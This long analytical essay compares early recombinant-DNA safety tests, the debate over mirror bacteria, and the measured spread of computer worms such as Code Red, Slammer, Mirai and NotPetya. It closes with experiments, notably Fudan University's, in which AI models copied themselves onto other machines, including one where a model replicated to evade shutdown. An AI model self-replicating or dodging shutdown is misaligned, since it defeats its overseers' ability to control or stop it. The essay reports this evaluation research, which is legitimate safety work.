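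Most of the research used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. Two British bacteriologists, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, published separate tests of it in Nature in 1975. Volunteers swallowed very large numbers of the bacteria, and the strain disappeared from their faeces within about a week, so K-12 has an R below 1 in the human gut. But Anderson found that K-12 occasionally passed a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, to bacteria that already lived in the volunteers, so a foreign gene might outlast the strain that brought it in. Stuart Levy and colleagues later repeated the test with a version of K-12 that the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had disabled for biological containment. That strain also disappeared within days, and they detected no transfer of its plasmid.

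A 1977 article in The Harvard Crimson explained that bacteria in the gut compete so hard that most new strains die out in days. This argument from mechanism was useful because it didn't depend much on which foreign gene the bacteria carried. Curtiss had supported the pause, but the National Library of Medicine records that he came to see experiments with K-12 as harmless and asked for looser rules.

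Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH designed an experiment to find out what a dangerous gene would do while the bacteria carrying it were still alive, which survival tests don't show. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in young hamsters and has no known effect on people. Mice are a sensitive detector of the virus because a tiny amount infects them, and the infection shows up as antibodies in their blood. The team put the complete DNA of the virus into disabled K-12. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others.

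The results appeared in Science in March 1979. No mouse caught polyoma from eating the bacteria or from being injected with them. Some mice did become infected when the researchers injected them with a bacterial virus carrying polyoma DNA, which showed that the DNA could still cause infection after being in a bacterium.

A negative result like this means more if researchers know how infectious the viral DNA is on its own. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that bare polyoma DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice by injection. Even so, injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was typically enough to cause infection. Mice that swallowed micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. The fear in 1974 was about infection through the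 gut, which turned out to be a very poor route even for pure viral DNA.

### How the rules loosened and what the tests left out

The mouse experiments only partly explain the looser rules, because the NIH made its first big revision in December 1978, before the results came out. By then American laboratories had carried out more than 250 recombinant DNA studies with no known illness. Specialists in infectious disease had also met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and agreed that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic strain. The polyoma results made it easier to relax the rules further, and from January 1980 the NIH allowed most experiments with K-12 under its lightest precautions.

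250 studies without a serious accident are only limited evidence of safety. If each study had carried a 1% chance of a serious accident, there would have been about an 8% chance of seeing none. Much stronger evidence came later, from decades of work in thousands of laboratories and from factories that grow engineered *E. coli* in huge tanks to make insulin.

Critics thought the people who planned the tests had wanted a reassuring answer. According to Grist, the historian Susan Wright based this case on the transcript of a planning meeting. Participants decided against using known pathogens, although one admitted that using them would have made more scientific sense, and another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also notes that some of the test animals developed tumours. The NIH nevertheless described the research as "perfectly safe" at a press conference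 in 1979.

No experiment with one mouse virus could justify those two words. Wright's account of the transcript is also damaging, because we can't learn much about strong bacteria by testing only weak ones. But Grist goes too far in claiming that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, since Rowe and Martin's team published its hamster tumour tests in Science that September.

The tests covered one virus in one weak strain and looked for one kind of harm. They left out hardier microbes and toxin genes. They also had no bearing on deliberate misuse, such as the engineered plague that Joy feared. Asilomar's organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet weapons programme later used genetic engineering.

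Scientists met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants signed an entreaty against creating mirror life. No laboratory can create it yet, whereas many could already do the paused experiments that scientists allowed to resume in 1975. In an article for Think Global Health, some of the scientists behind the mirror life warning reported that work towards mirror bacteria had halted.

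### What a mirror bacterium would be

Some molecules come in two forms that are mirror images but can't be laid exactly on top of one another, like a left and a right hand. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, with minor exceptions, such as a few right-handed amino acids in bacterial cell walls. Nobody knows why life uses these forms rather than their mirror images.

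A mirror bacterium would have mirror-image versions of all these molecules. With suitable food and no other organisms nearby, it would grow just like its natural counterpart. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because too many molecules would have to flip at once.

Many of the people who now oppose making mirror bacteria found the idea appealing not long ago. In 2019 a workshop of about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund work towards them. John Glass, who took part, told Ornes that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started to worry at about the same time, and in 2022 he took his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to look for a flaw in the argument, and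 none found one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published the warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans, but they gave no probability. Most of them had been sceptical at first, and some had spent years on research that pointed towards mirror cells. The warning is somewhat more credible because these researchers gave up a goal of their own. But many of the experts first heard the case from colleagues who already believed it, and failing to refute it in conversation was not a test of the argument.

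The warning about mirror bacteria depends on a series of steps: somebody builds one, it finds enough to eat, immune systems fail to stop it, predators fail to eat it, and it spreads. The strength of the evidence varies a good deal between steps.

### Building one, and feeding it

Chemists made the first mirror protein in 1992 and can now make mirror DNA more than a thousand units long. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China works on mirror molecules and is the best-known critic of the warning. Zhu (2025) writes that his group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest anyone has reported. The group has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome and is still years away. A bacterium is far more complicated, with hundreds to thousands of kinds of component, and nobody has assembled even a natural living cell from separate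 parts.

Adamala and colleagues estimate that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away. *Mirror life* (2025), a set of April slides from the group that issued the warning, gives a range of 10 to 30 years, and Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, found that most experts say something similar. Zhu considers the task well beyond present-day science, which is compatible with the other estimates, since something impossible now can be routine in 2050. All of these are expert estimates of an event with no precedent, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that AI is helping to bring it closer. AI has recently progressed faster than forecasters predicted, so the later dates deserve some suspicion.

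A mirror bacterium would have trouble finding food, because most of the sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness. But ordinary *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and a mirror version should live on them equally well. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, judge that soil, fresh water and animal tissue contain enough of these nutrients to support growth. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a gross competitive disadvantage. Cooper and Sweere agree that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than natural rivals, but disagree that this would be enough to stop them.

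Researchers can test this link safely because, by symmetry, an ordinary bacterium surrounded by mirror nutrients has the same difficulties as a mirror bacterium surrounded by natural ones. Experiments with harmless, existing bacteria can therefore show how much a mirror bacterium's growth would slow. Cooper and Sweere also say that nobody knows whether the many wrong-handed substances in soil or water would poison a mirror cell. The limited research so far suggests that they are toxic only at concentrations higher than those found in nature.

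### Immune defences

Immune cells detect bacteria largely through receptors that fit the shapes of particular bacterial molecules, and mirror versions of those molecules should fit badly or not at all. The immunologist Timothy Hand told Ornes that he was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that the body has to detect a bacterium and cut it into pieces before most antibody production can begin.

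Tests with mirror molecules support his concern. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. In *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*, a talk to immunologists, Stamper (2026) reviewed the published work and found mostly weak or absent responses. Some of the old samples may have been contaminated with natural amino acids, which would make the immune system look better at recognising mirror proteins than it is.

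But unlike a purified protein, a bacterium has glycans on its surface. These are complex carbohydrates whose handedness is less uniform, and Zhu notes that they might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins do. D. Perrin responded to the Science article by complaining of an "inflated view of the danger", an objection the American Association of Immunologists also reported (AAI, 2025).

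The anthrax bacterium provides a partial natural test of whether the immune system can recognise mirror material, because its capsule is made of a right-handed amino acid. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point out that the capsule can stimulate antibodies, and that an experimental vaccine based on it helped immune cells to swallow the bacteria. The immune system can therefore recognise at least some mirror material. The example is only partly reassuring, because the capsule is also one of the main reasons anthrax resists immune cells so well.

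Some defences hardly depend on handedness. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* (2025) emphasises complement, a set of blood proteins that attack any surface lacking the right protective markers. Natural pathogens survive this attack by cutting up or blocking the proteins, but mirror versions of the molecules they use to do this would not work on our proteins. By this argument, a mirror bacterium would be easier to kill than an ordinary one. *Mirror Image Biology* (Kamat, 2025) also lists several defences that should still work against mirror cells, though perhaps more slowly.

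Cooper and Sweere accept that parts of complement would still work against mirror bacteria, but they doubt that the body would make enough of these defences if nothing had signalled an infection. They say the outcome depends mainly on how the defences are connected. If they work in parallel, the ones that still function can make up for the rest, but if they work in series, one broken step can disable a whole pathway.

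Cooper and Sweere compare the threat from mirror bacteria with what happens to people born with immune disorders. One disorder disables many of the receptors that detect bacteria, and another prevents most antibody responses. Both cause severe infections from early life, and at least 40% of patients die despite treatment. The comparison is useful, but it could overstate or understate the danger. People with the receptor disorder are vulnerable to only a few kinds of bacteria, and those who survive childhood usually get much better, probably because their antibodies take over. The bacteria that kill them are also natural ones, with ways of invading human tissue that Cooper and Sweere expect would fail in mirror form. On the other hand, a mirror bacterium might avoid both detection and antibodies, and no common inherited disorder shows how people lacking both defenses would fare against such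 a poorly equipped invader.

Mirror bacteria would probably evade much of the immune system, but nobody knows whether they could grow fast enough inside a healthy person to overcome the remaining defenses. Treatment might help a little. Some existing antibiotics have no handedness and should still work, but simulations reported in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* (2026) suggest that others would bind less well. In *Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life*, Wang (2026) described mice that made antibodies after researchers injected them with mirror protein fragments attached to a carrier, but nobody has shown that such antibodies protect an animal.

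### Predators and the balance of births and deaths

Most bacteria in nature die because a virus infects them or a larger microbe eats them. A virus could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium because the cell could not read the virus's genes. This is one of the firmest claims in the argument, since it follows from basic chemistry. Microbes that eat bacteria might still swallow mirror cells but would have trouble digesting them. Cooper and Sweere cite an experiment in which researchers put short pieces of natural and mirror DNA into pond water. The natural DNA lasted a day, and the mirror DNA was still readable a year later. The experiment shows how well mirror molecules resist decay, but handedness would give a living cell almost no protection against cold or drought.

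Poor food would lower a mirror bacterium's R by slowing its growth, while escaping viruses and predators would raise it by preventing deaths. An ordinary bacterium with a steady population has an R of 1. If viruses and predators cause 80% of its deaths, a mirror version that escapes them all will spread as long as it grows at more than a fifth of the normal rate. If they cause half the deaths, it must grow at more than half the normal rate. Researchers could estimate the mirror bacterium's growth rate and the share of deaths due to viruses and predators in particular places without making a mirror cell, though nobody has yet done so well enough to settle the dispute.

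K-12 vanished from the guts of the volunteers who swallowed it in the 1970s, mainly because resident bacteria outcompeted it for food and space. Cooper and Sweere concede that this kind of competition has little to do with handedness, so a mirror version of K-12 should do no better in the gut, and probably worse. The warning is more plausible for places with few competitors, such as inside an animal's body once the bacteria have got past the skin or the gut wall.

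Participants in the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) also said that comparison with famous invasive species may overstate how often a newcomer takes hold. Biologists know how fast successful invaders spread because they can still study them, but organisms that failed left few traces. Cooper and Sweere accept that many arrivals might fail, but reply that the risk builds up with each arrival because one success could be impossible to reverse.

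In a passage that Hanks quotes, the technical report says that releasing mirror viruses to attack mirror bacteria might reduce the bacteria's numbers but would have little realistic prospect of preventing large and irreversible harm. Biological containment, the idea from Asilomar, would help only against accidents. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but someone else could later make one without that dependence. Accidents also happen in good laboratories. Cooper and Sweere cite a study of about 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human activity exposed people to dangerous pathogens, mostly by accident.

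### Where to draw the line

Very few people argue for making a mirror bacterium. Zhu thinks a ban on creating dangerous organisms of either handedness should be uncontroversial, but he objects to restricting research that comes long before such an organism. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than natural ones and provoke milder immune reactions, and dozens are already in development as drugs. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on most of that work, so the disagreement is mainly about the mirror ribosome. Zhu wants one because it could produce mirror proteins for medicine much faster. Adamala regards it as the natural place to stop because she thinks the remaining path to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward.

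Zhu would instead wait to bring in rules until somebody builds a natural cell from separate biological parts, because a mirror cell would still be much harder to build. Waiting would give researchers time to learn more, so regulators could write better rules. The weakness of this plan is that it relies on a forecast of how long after the natural cell a mirror cell would follow. Governments could probably act in time if the gap were 15 years, but they might not if it were two.

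Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Zhu's laboratory is building the ribosome that Adamala does not want anyone to build. Some of the warning's authors founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that employs Sweere. The fund asked for the National Academies workshop and sponsored the session at which Stamper and Wang spoke. Independent experiments would be more useful than another panel.

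Ellington told Ornes that mirror organisms were "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he also thought the question deserved more study. Imperiale and Casadevall, who had spent years on the similar dispute over making flu viruses more transmissible, reached a position close to the warning's. They concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits, partly because chemists can look for other ways to make the same molecules.

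Scientific bodies have mostly followed that view. In July 2025 the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, as CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* reports. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. Experts convened by the British government's science office recommended preventing the creation of replicating mirror organisms, according to *Mirror-image life*, and in March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General published a brief on the risks. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urged American policymakers to start work on laws and treaties now because these take a long time.

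The support is broad but not unanimous or binding. Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to a list of topics open to misuse. The US Congressional Research Service described the call for a moratorium without endorsing it. At the National Academies workshop, the legal scholar Alta Charo pointed out that nobody could enforce the UNESCO moratorium. Participants also said that significant evidence was missing, and still disagreed about how mirror cells would fare in nature.

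### How much a partial test can settle

Researchers could test recombinant DNA in stages, starting with disabled bacteria and a virus that doesn't harm people. Each harmless result made it reasonable to try something slightly bolder. A mistake at any stage would probably have caused a local accident with a strain that was already dying out. The polyoma experiments settled only a small question, and years of ordinary use settled the larger one. That use was itself a test, and a risky one if the fears had been right.

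Mirror bacteria don't allow that approach, because the first bold step might be irreversible. Researchers can instead test parts of the warning separately, using molecules that can't reproduce. Such tests are better at weakening the warning than at confirming it. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose someone gives the worst case a 10% chance, and researchers expose animals to a realistic mixture of mirror bacterial molecules. A weak immune response has a 95% chance of occurring if the worst case is true and a 70% chance if it is false, since mirror molecules are usually hard for the body to detect anyway. A weak response should then raise the 10% to only about 13%, while a strong response should lower it to about 2%. A strong response would change the estimate more than a weak one as long as most people already expect a weak response.

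Adamala and colleagues say they would reconsider if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, but they don't say what evidence would count. A strong immune response in several kinds of animal could count against the threat to health, and experiments showing that bacteria barely grow on food of the opposite handedness could count against the threat to ecosystems, but neither result would rule out the other threat. After Wang's talk, a panel raised the question of how to make realistic mirror samples without helping someone make mirror bacteria.

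One possible test is to look for mirror microbes in nature, which wouldn't require anyone to build one. Biologists have never grown most of the world's microbes in a laboratory, and Zhu, as well as Imperiale and Casadevall, suggests that some of them may be mirror life. There is no evidence for this, and most scientists think it unlikely. But if someone found a mirror microbe, it would mean that other living things had already been coping with at least one kind.

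## How computer worms were predicted to spread and how they did

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network without anyone's help. Its author may use it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. People have released worms many times, and researchers have measured how they spread, so we can compare what experts forecast with what happened. We can't do this for mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, or for assemblers.

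The early worms were meant to be useful. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox wrote several that did harmless jobs such as posting announcements. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* that researchers gave up the idea after realising how badly a malfunction could turn out. They relinquished the technology voluntarily, as Joy later recommended, but their decision did not bind anyone else. On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that stopped large computers across the United States. It kept reinfecting machines until the extra copies used up their capacity. Administrators got rid of it within days by disconnecting machines and sharing fixes.

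The common claim that the Morris worm infected 10% of the internet rests on guesses about both the number of connected computers and the share infected, according to a later account by the programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris. A participant in the 2001 mailing-list thread *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* repeats the figure. Nobody had good measurements of a large outbreak until 2001.

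### The logistic model and Code Red

A worm can't keep doubling, because it runs out of machines to infect. The logistic model describes this with one equation:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and t is time in hours. K is the number of new machines that each infected machine takes over per hour at the start, when nearly every target is still uninfected. While a is tiny, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/K (about 0.69/K). As a approaches 1, almost every attempt reaches a machine that already has the worm, and growth stops. In the earlier formula for R, K corresponds to β and 1 − a to s, but γ is zero because the model assumes that infected machines never recover.

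In July 2001 a worm called Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted the model to the traffic arriving at one site and got a K of 1.8 per hour. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) counted 359,104 infected machines in about 13 hours. With those two figures, the model gives the following course for the infection.

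| Hours from the halfway point | Share infected | Machines infected | New victims per infected machine per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.07% | 270 | 1.80 |
| −2 | 2.7% | 9,600 | 1.75 |
| −1 | 14% | 51,000 | 1.54 |
| 0 | 50% | 180,000 | 0.90 |
| +1 | 86% | 308,000 | 0.26 |
| +2 | 97% | 350,000 | 0.05 |

Four hours before the halfway point, the worm would have looked like a minor problem.

For such a simple equation, the model agrees well with the outbreak on two rough checks. It predicts that a worm starting from a single machine will infect half of the vulnerable machines in 7.1 hours. The outbreak began at about 10:00 Greenwich time, and the fitted curve reaches halfway just before 17:00. The model also predicts a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute. Moore and Shannon measured more than 2,000, although a gap in their data hides the exact peak.

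But the model could not predict how the outbreak would end. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to, and it was due to start again on 1 August. The day before, someone in the mailing-list thread predicted that it would infect 100,000 to 300,000 machines within a few hours. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 by the end of the first day, which was within the predicted range, though the worm took longer than predicted to reach that number.

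The second outbreak also shows that K is easy to overinterpret. K had fallen to 0.7, and since a worm that searches at random finds victims in proportion to how many there are, Staniford and colleagues inferred that a little under 40% as many machines were vulnerable as in the first outbreak. Direct evidence suggested that the number had fallen less. The August count of infected machines was 77% of July's, and Moore and colleagues found from random samples of July's victims that only about 32% had installed the patch before the worm returned. One possible reason for the low K is that the worm restarted after American offices had closed, since many of the infected machines seem to have been office computers that people switched off at night.

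Despite heavy news coverage beforehand, the share of machines patched rose to 64% only after Code Red came back. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion to recover from Code Red and a later worm that used the same weakness. Moore and Shannon nevertheless wrote that Code Red did little actual damage, and that the internet had "dodged a bullet". Both can be true, because cleaning up hundreds of thousands of machines is expensive even if the worm destroyed nothing on them.

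Counts of infected machines can also be too high. In the first half of August, Moore and colleagues saw two million internet addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Many machines get a new address each time they connect, so counting addresses over several weeks counts the same machine repeatedly.

### A prediction tested within months

In August 2002 Staniford and colleagues predicted that a well-designed worm could infect most vulnerable machines in "well under an hour, possibly less than 15 minutes". In their simulation of 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that searched ten times as fast as one resembling Code Red needed a little under an hour. With a head start and less duplicated searching, it needed roughly 15 minutes. They based the prediction on how worms spread. They did not say when someone would release such a worm, but they did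 specify what observers would see if it happened.

The Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, a team that included all three forecasters, reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They identified about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number might be considerably higher.

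In a column the following month, Bradner (2003) judged that the forecasters had been too conservative. That is a little harsh, since ten minutes falls within "possibly less than 15". But the forecast was partly wrong about what would make that speed possible. Slammer spread that fast without the head start the forecasters had thought important. It was only 376 bytes long, and early on each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, 40 times as many as the fastest worm in the simulation.

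The published doubling time of 8.5 seconds for Slammer is too long. Moore and colleagues derived it from a K of 7 per minute, and a minute divided by seven is the average time a copy took to find one new victim. The population doubles sooner than that because new copies start searching immediately. The model's doubling time is ln 2/K, or about 6 seconds. The figure of 37 minutes usually given for Code Red seems to have the same problem, and the corrected value is 23 to 26 minutes, depending on which fit one uses. Slammer was more than 200 times faster than Code Red with or without these corrections.

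The logistic model fitted Slammer extremely well at first, then failed abruptly. If the growth rate K had stayed at 7 per minute, the worm would have gone from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in about two minutes. But after roughly three minutes, the total rate of infection attempts levelled off at 55 million a second because the copies had filled the network links they needed to spread. Some networks shut down under the load. The model treats K as a constant, but the worm's own traffic reduced it. Staniford and colleagues had mentioned congestion as a possible obstacle and called it difficult to analyse. Congestion would limit a replicator as large as an AI model much more tightly.

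"How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time" described a worm that could infect almost every vulnerable server in under 30 seconds. No known worm has done this. Slammer gives some reason to doubt that one could, because even a 376-byte program ran short of bandwidth as it spread, but it doesn't refute the idea.

Human defenders were far too slow to affect Slammer's spread. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a fuller account by the same team, reports that many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but it had infected nearly every machine it could long before then. The blocking did relieve the congestion, and it was unusually easy because little legitimate traffic looked like Slammer's. A patch that Microsoft had released about six months earlier could have limited the spread.

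### Whether replication on networks is only a nuisance

Joy had called replication on networks a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or take down a network or service. Slammer did its harm in the second way, by overloading networks, and carried no instructions to damage anything. But the seriousness of an outage depends on what people use the network for, and Slammer disrupted airline flights, cash machines and the terminals that emergency dispatchers used in Bellevue, Washington.

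In 2016 a worm-like program called Mirai turned home routers, security cameras and video recorders into a botnet. Antonakakis, April and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that its early doubling time was about 75 minutes, slower than Code Red's. Mirai infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Extrapolating from the ten-minute count at the 75-minute doubling rate would have predicted more than 600 million infected devices at 20 hours.

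Restarting a device removed Mirai, although the device could soon be reinfected. So γ was well above zero, and the botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices instead of infecting every vulnerable one. At that size, new infections roughly balanced losses, so R was close to 1. In November 2016 a new version that attacked a different weakness in routers pushed the total to a peak of 600,000. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000. Antonakakis and colleagues think Deutsche Telekom's patching of its customers' routers best explains the drop after the peak. They also suspect that other network operators acted, because infections at one Colombian company fell by 98.5%.

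Mirai's operators used the devices to flood other people's websites and services with traffic, in more than 15,000 separate attacks. One attack, on the internet company Dyn, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day. Joy's description doesn't cover this kind of harm, because the victims had no infected machines and the owners of the infected cameras mostly noticed nothing. Staniford and colleagues had warned that control of a million machines could play a significant role in a war. Mirai's operators had more than half that number at the peak, but they mostly caused temporary outages. That may reflect their aims as much as the limits of their power, since many of their targets were game servers.

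NotPetya, released in June 2017, is the strongest evidence against Joy's word "nuisance". It made infected computers unusable. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020), a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals lost its most important computer systems, including those for surgery and cardiology, for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. The department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, but no court has tried them.

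The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide cost, repeated in CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*, is as much as $10 billion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative tried to check this figure by adding up the losses that companies had reported publicly, and reached $4.9 billion. The other half or so is not publicly documented but could be real, because firms also suffered when their suppliers stopped working. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that the damage to customers of the firms hit amplified the initial fall in profits four-fold.

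Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) gives an estimate from the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. This is hard to reconcile with the losses of companies such as the Danish shipping firm Maersk, which put its own at $300 million, unless ESET was counting infections rather than financial losses. In Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), economists at the New York Federal Reserve say that the attack spread beyond its original target inadvertently. If so, a government released a self-replicating weapon and failed to contain it.

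NotPetya soon stopped spreading because it ruined the machines it needed in order to spread. Brown and Duguid had reassured Joy with much the same argument, that viruses which kill their hosts too efficiently don't spread far. NotPetya still harmed hospitals before it stopped.

Joy's claim is mostly correct if taken literally, since NotPetya did disable machines and take down networks. But he underestimated how much would come to depend on machines and networks.

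### Why speed was easier to predict than harm

Forecasters could predict a worm's speed because it depends mainly on how fast each copy searches and how many machines are vulnerable, which they could measure or assume in advance. The equation leaves out patching, disconnection and the attacker's aims. These hardly matter over ten minutes, when people have no time to react, but over several weeks they determine how long the outbreak lasts and how much harm it does. Slammer spread hundreds of times faster than Mirai, but nobody could use it to attack a chosen target. NotPetya cost more than either because its creators meant to destroy things.

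Predictions about what attackers would do have a mixed record. After Slammer, Moore and colleagues warned that fast worms made even small groups of vulnerable machines worth attacking. The Witty worm bore this out in March 2004, when it infected most of about 12,000 vulnerable machines in 45 minutes and damaged data on their disks. But the team also expected fast worms to become "standard tools in an attacker's arsenal", and this mostly didn't happen. Later in 2004 Microsoft began to switch on the Windows firewall by default, which protected many machines. Criminals also had less reason to release a worm that everyone would notice within minutes when a quiet botnet could earn money for months.

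In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public store of free software packages that programmers build into their own products. It stole developers' login credentials and infected other packages those developers maintained. The US government's cybersecurity agency counted more than 500 infected packages, a tiny share of the millions on npm, but a single popular package can be part of a huge number of programs. GitHub, the company that runs npm, removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads that showed signs of the worm.

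GitHub could act quickly because it controlled the store, whereas Slammer's victims were spread across thousands of separate networks. But removing the packages didn't make the stolen credentials secret again or stop anyone from writing another version. One appeared in November 2025 and published stolen secrets in more than 25,000 code repositories.

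## Experiments in which AI models copy themselves

The worms released so far carried fixed instructions. Slammer, for example, could infect only machines with one particular weakness. An AI model that copied itself could examine each new machine and work out how to get in and run there. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether models can do this. In nearly every test, the researchers told the model to spread and gave it machines on which it had a fair chance of succeeding.

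### What a model has to copy

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that it acquires in training. A computer that has the weights and some ordinary software can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that criminals who used to buy stolen access to other companies' models can now download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and run it themselves. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, keeps the weights on its own servers, so a closed model can't copy itself unless it or somebody else steals the weights first.

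Z.ai can't delete other people's downloads of the weights it has published. But a downloaded file does nothing until a computer runs it. The fear is that copies will run with nobody controlling them, and running a copy takes a lot of memory. A model's size is its number of weights multiplied by the number of bits used for each.

| Model | Weights | Size at 16 bits each | Size at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
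| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 18 gigabytes | 4.5 gigabytes |
| Gemma4-26B | 26 billion | 52 gigabytes | 13 gigabytes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | 35 gigabytes |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,490 gigabytes | 370 gigabytes |

The cheap TV boxes that Anthropic used in October 2026 had 4 gigabytes of memory each. Even the smallest of these models, quantized to 4 bits per weight, is slightly too large to fit on one.

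### The Fudan University studies

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first experiment in which AI models copied themselves, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two open-weight models to software that let them run commands on a computer, then told each model to start a second running copy of itself on the same computer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five. Neither model refused. In three trials Llama failed to identify what a copy would need, and in one failed trial a system shut down its own model by mistake.

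Ten trials give only a rough idea of the true success rates. The 95% intervals run from about 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear about one time in seven. The intervals account only for chance variation between repeats of the same test. A thousand trials on the same computer would narrow them a great deal but would not show how either model would do on a different computer.

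In *Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line?*, a critic on the forum LessWrong called the self-copying task rather trivial. It took roughly 30 steps of writing code and typing commands, which language models were known to do well, and it fell short of the evaluation group METR's threshold for autonomous replication. The critic still accepted that the systems had copied themselves. That seems right, and the finding was worth knowing because OpenAI and Google had recently given stronger models their lowest risk rating for this ability.

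The group's next study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models ten times each. This time a system had to copy itself to a separate virtual machine, though again one it already had access to. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from one trial in ten for a model with 14 billion weights to seven in ten for one with 123 billion.

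Eleven is probably an undercount, because a system with a 10% chance of success in each trial would fail all ten about 35% of the time. The same problem affects the study's finding that only models scoring above 39 on a general test of ability could replicate. Pan and colleagues treat this score as a threshold, but if success declines gradually as models get weaker, ten trials could make the decline look abrupt.

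The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench splits replication into component tasks and tests each one separately. A model that passes every test may still fail to combine the tasks. The main strength of the Fudan studies is that they tested a whole sequence, but that sequence began after the model had found a suitable machine.

### From a copy to a population

Pan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a chain of copies might eventually lead to "an uncontrolled population of AIs". They had some evidence for such a chain, because a system they told to copy itself and pass the same instruction to its copy sometimes did both. In another test, they played the part of a bad actor and added code that instructed the system to copy itself whenever somebody tried to shut it down. The system did so and the copy survived, but in both tests the intention to replicate came from a person.

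Whether copies turn into a population depends on R, which here is the success rate multiplied by the number of suitable machines each copy tries before it stops. With one try each, R would be 0.5 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen, and both would die out. With two tries each, R would be 1 for Llama, which would hold steady, and 1.8 for Qwen, which would grow. The researchers measured the success rate but set the number of machines by providing one.

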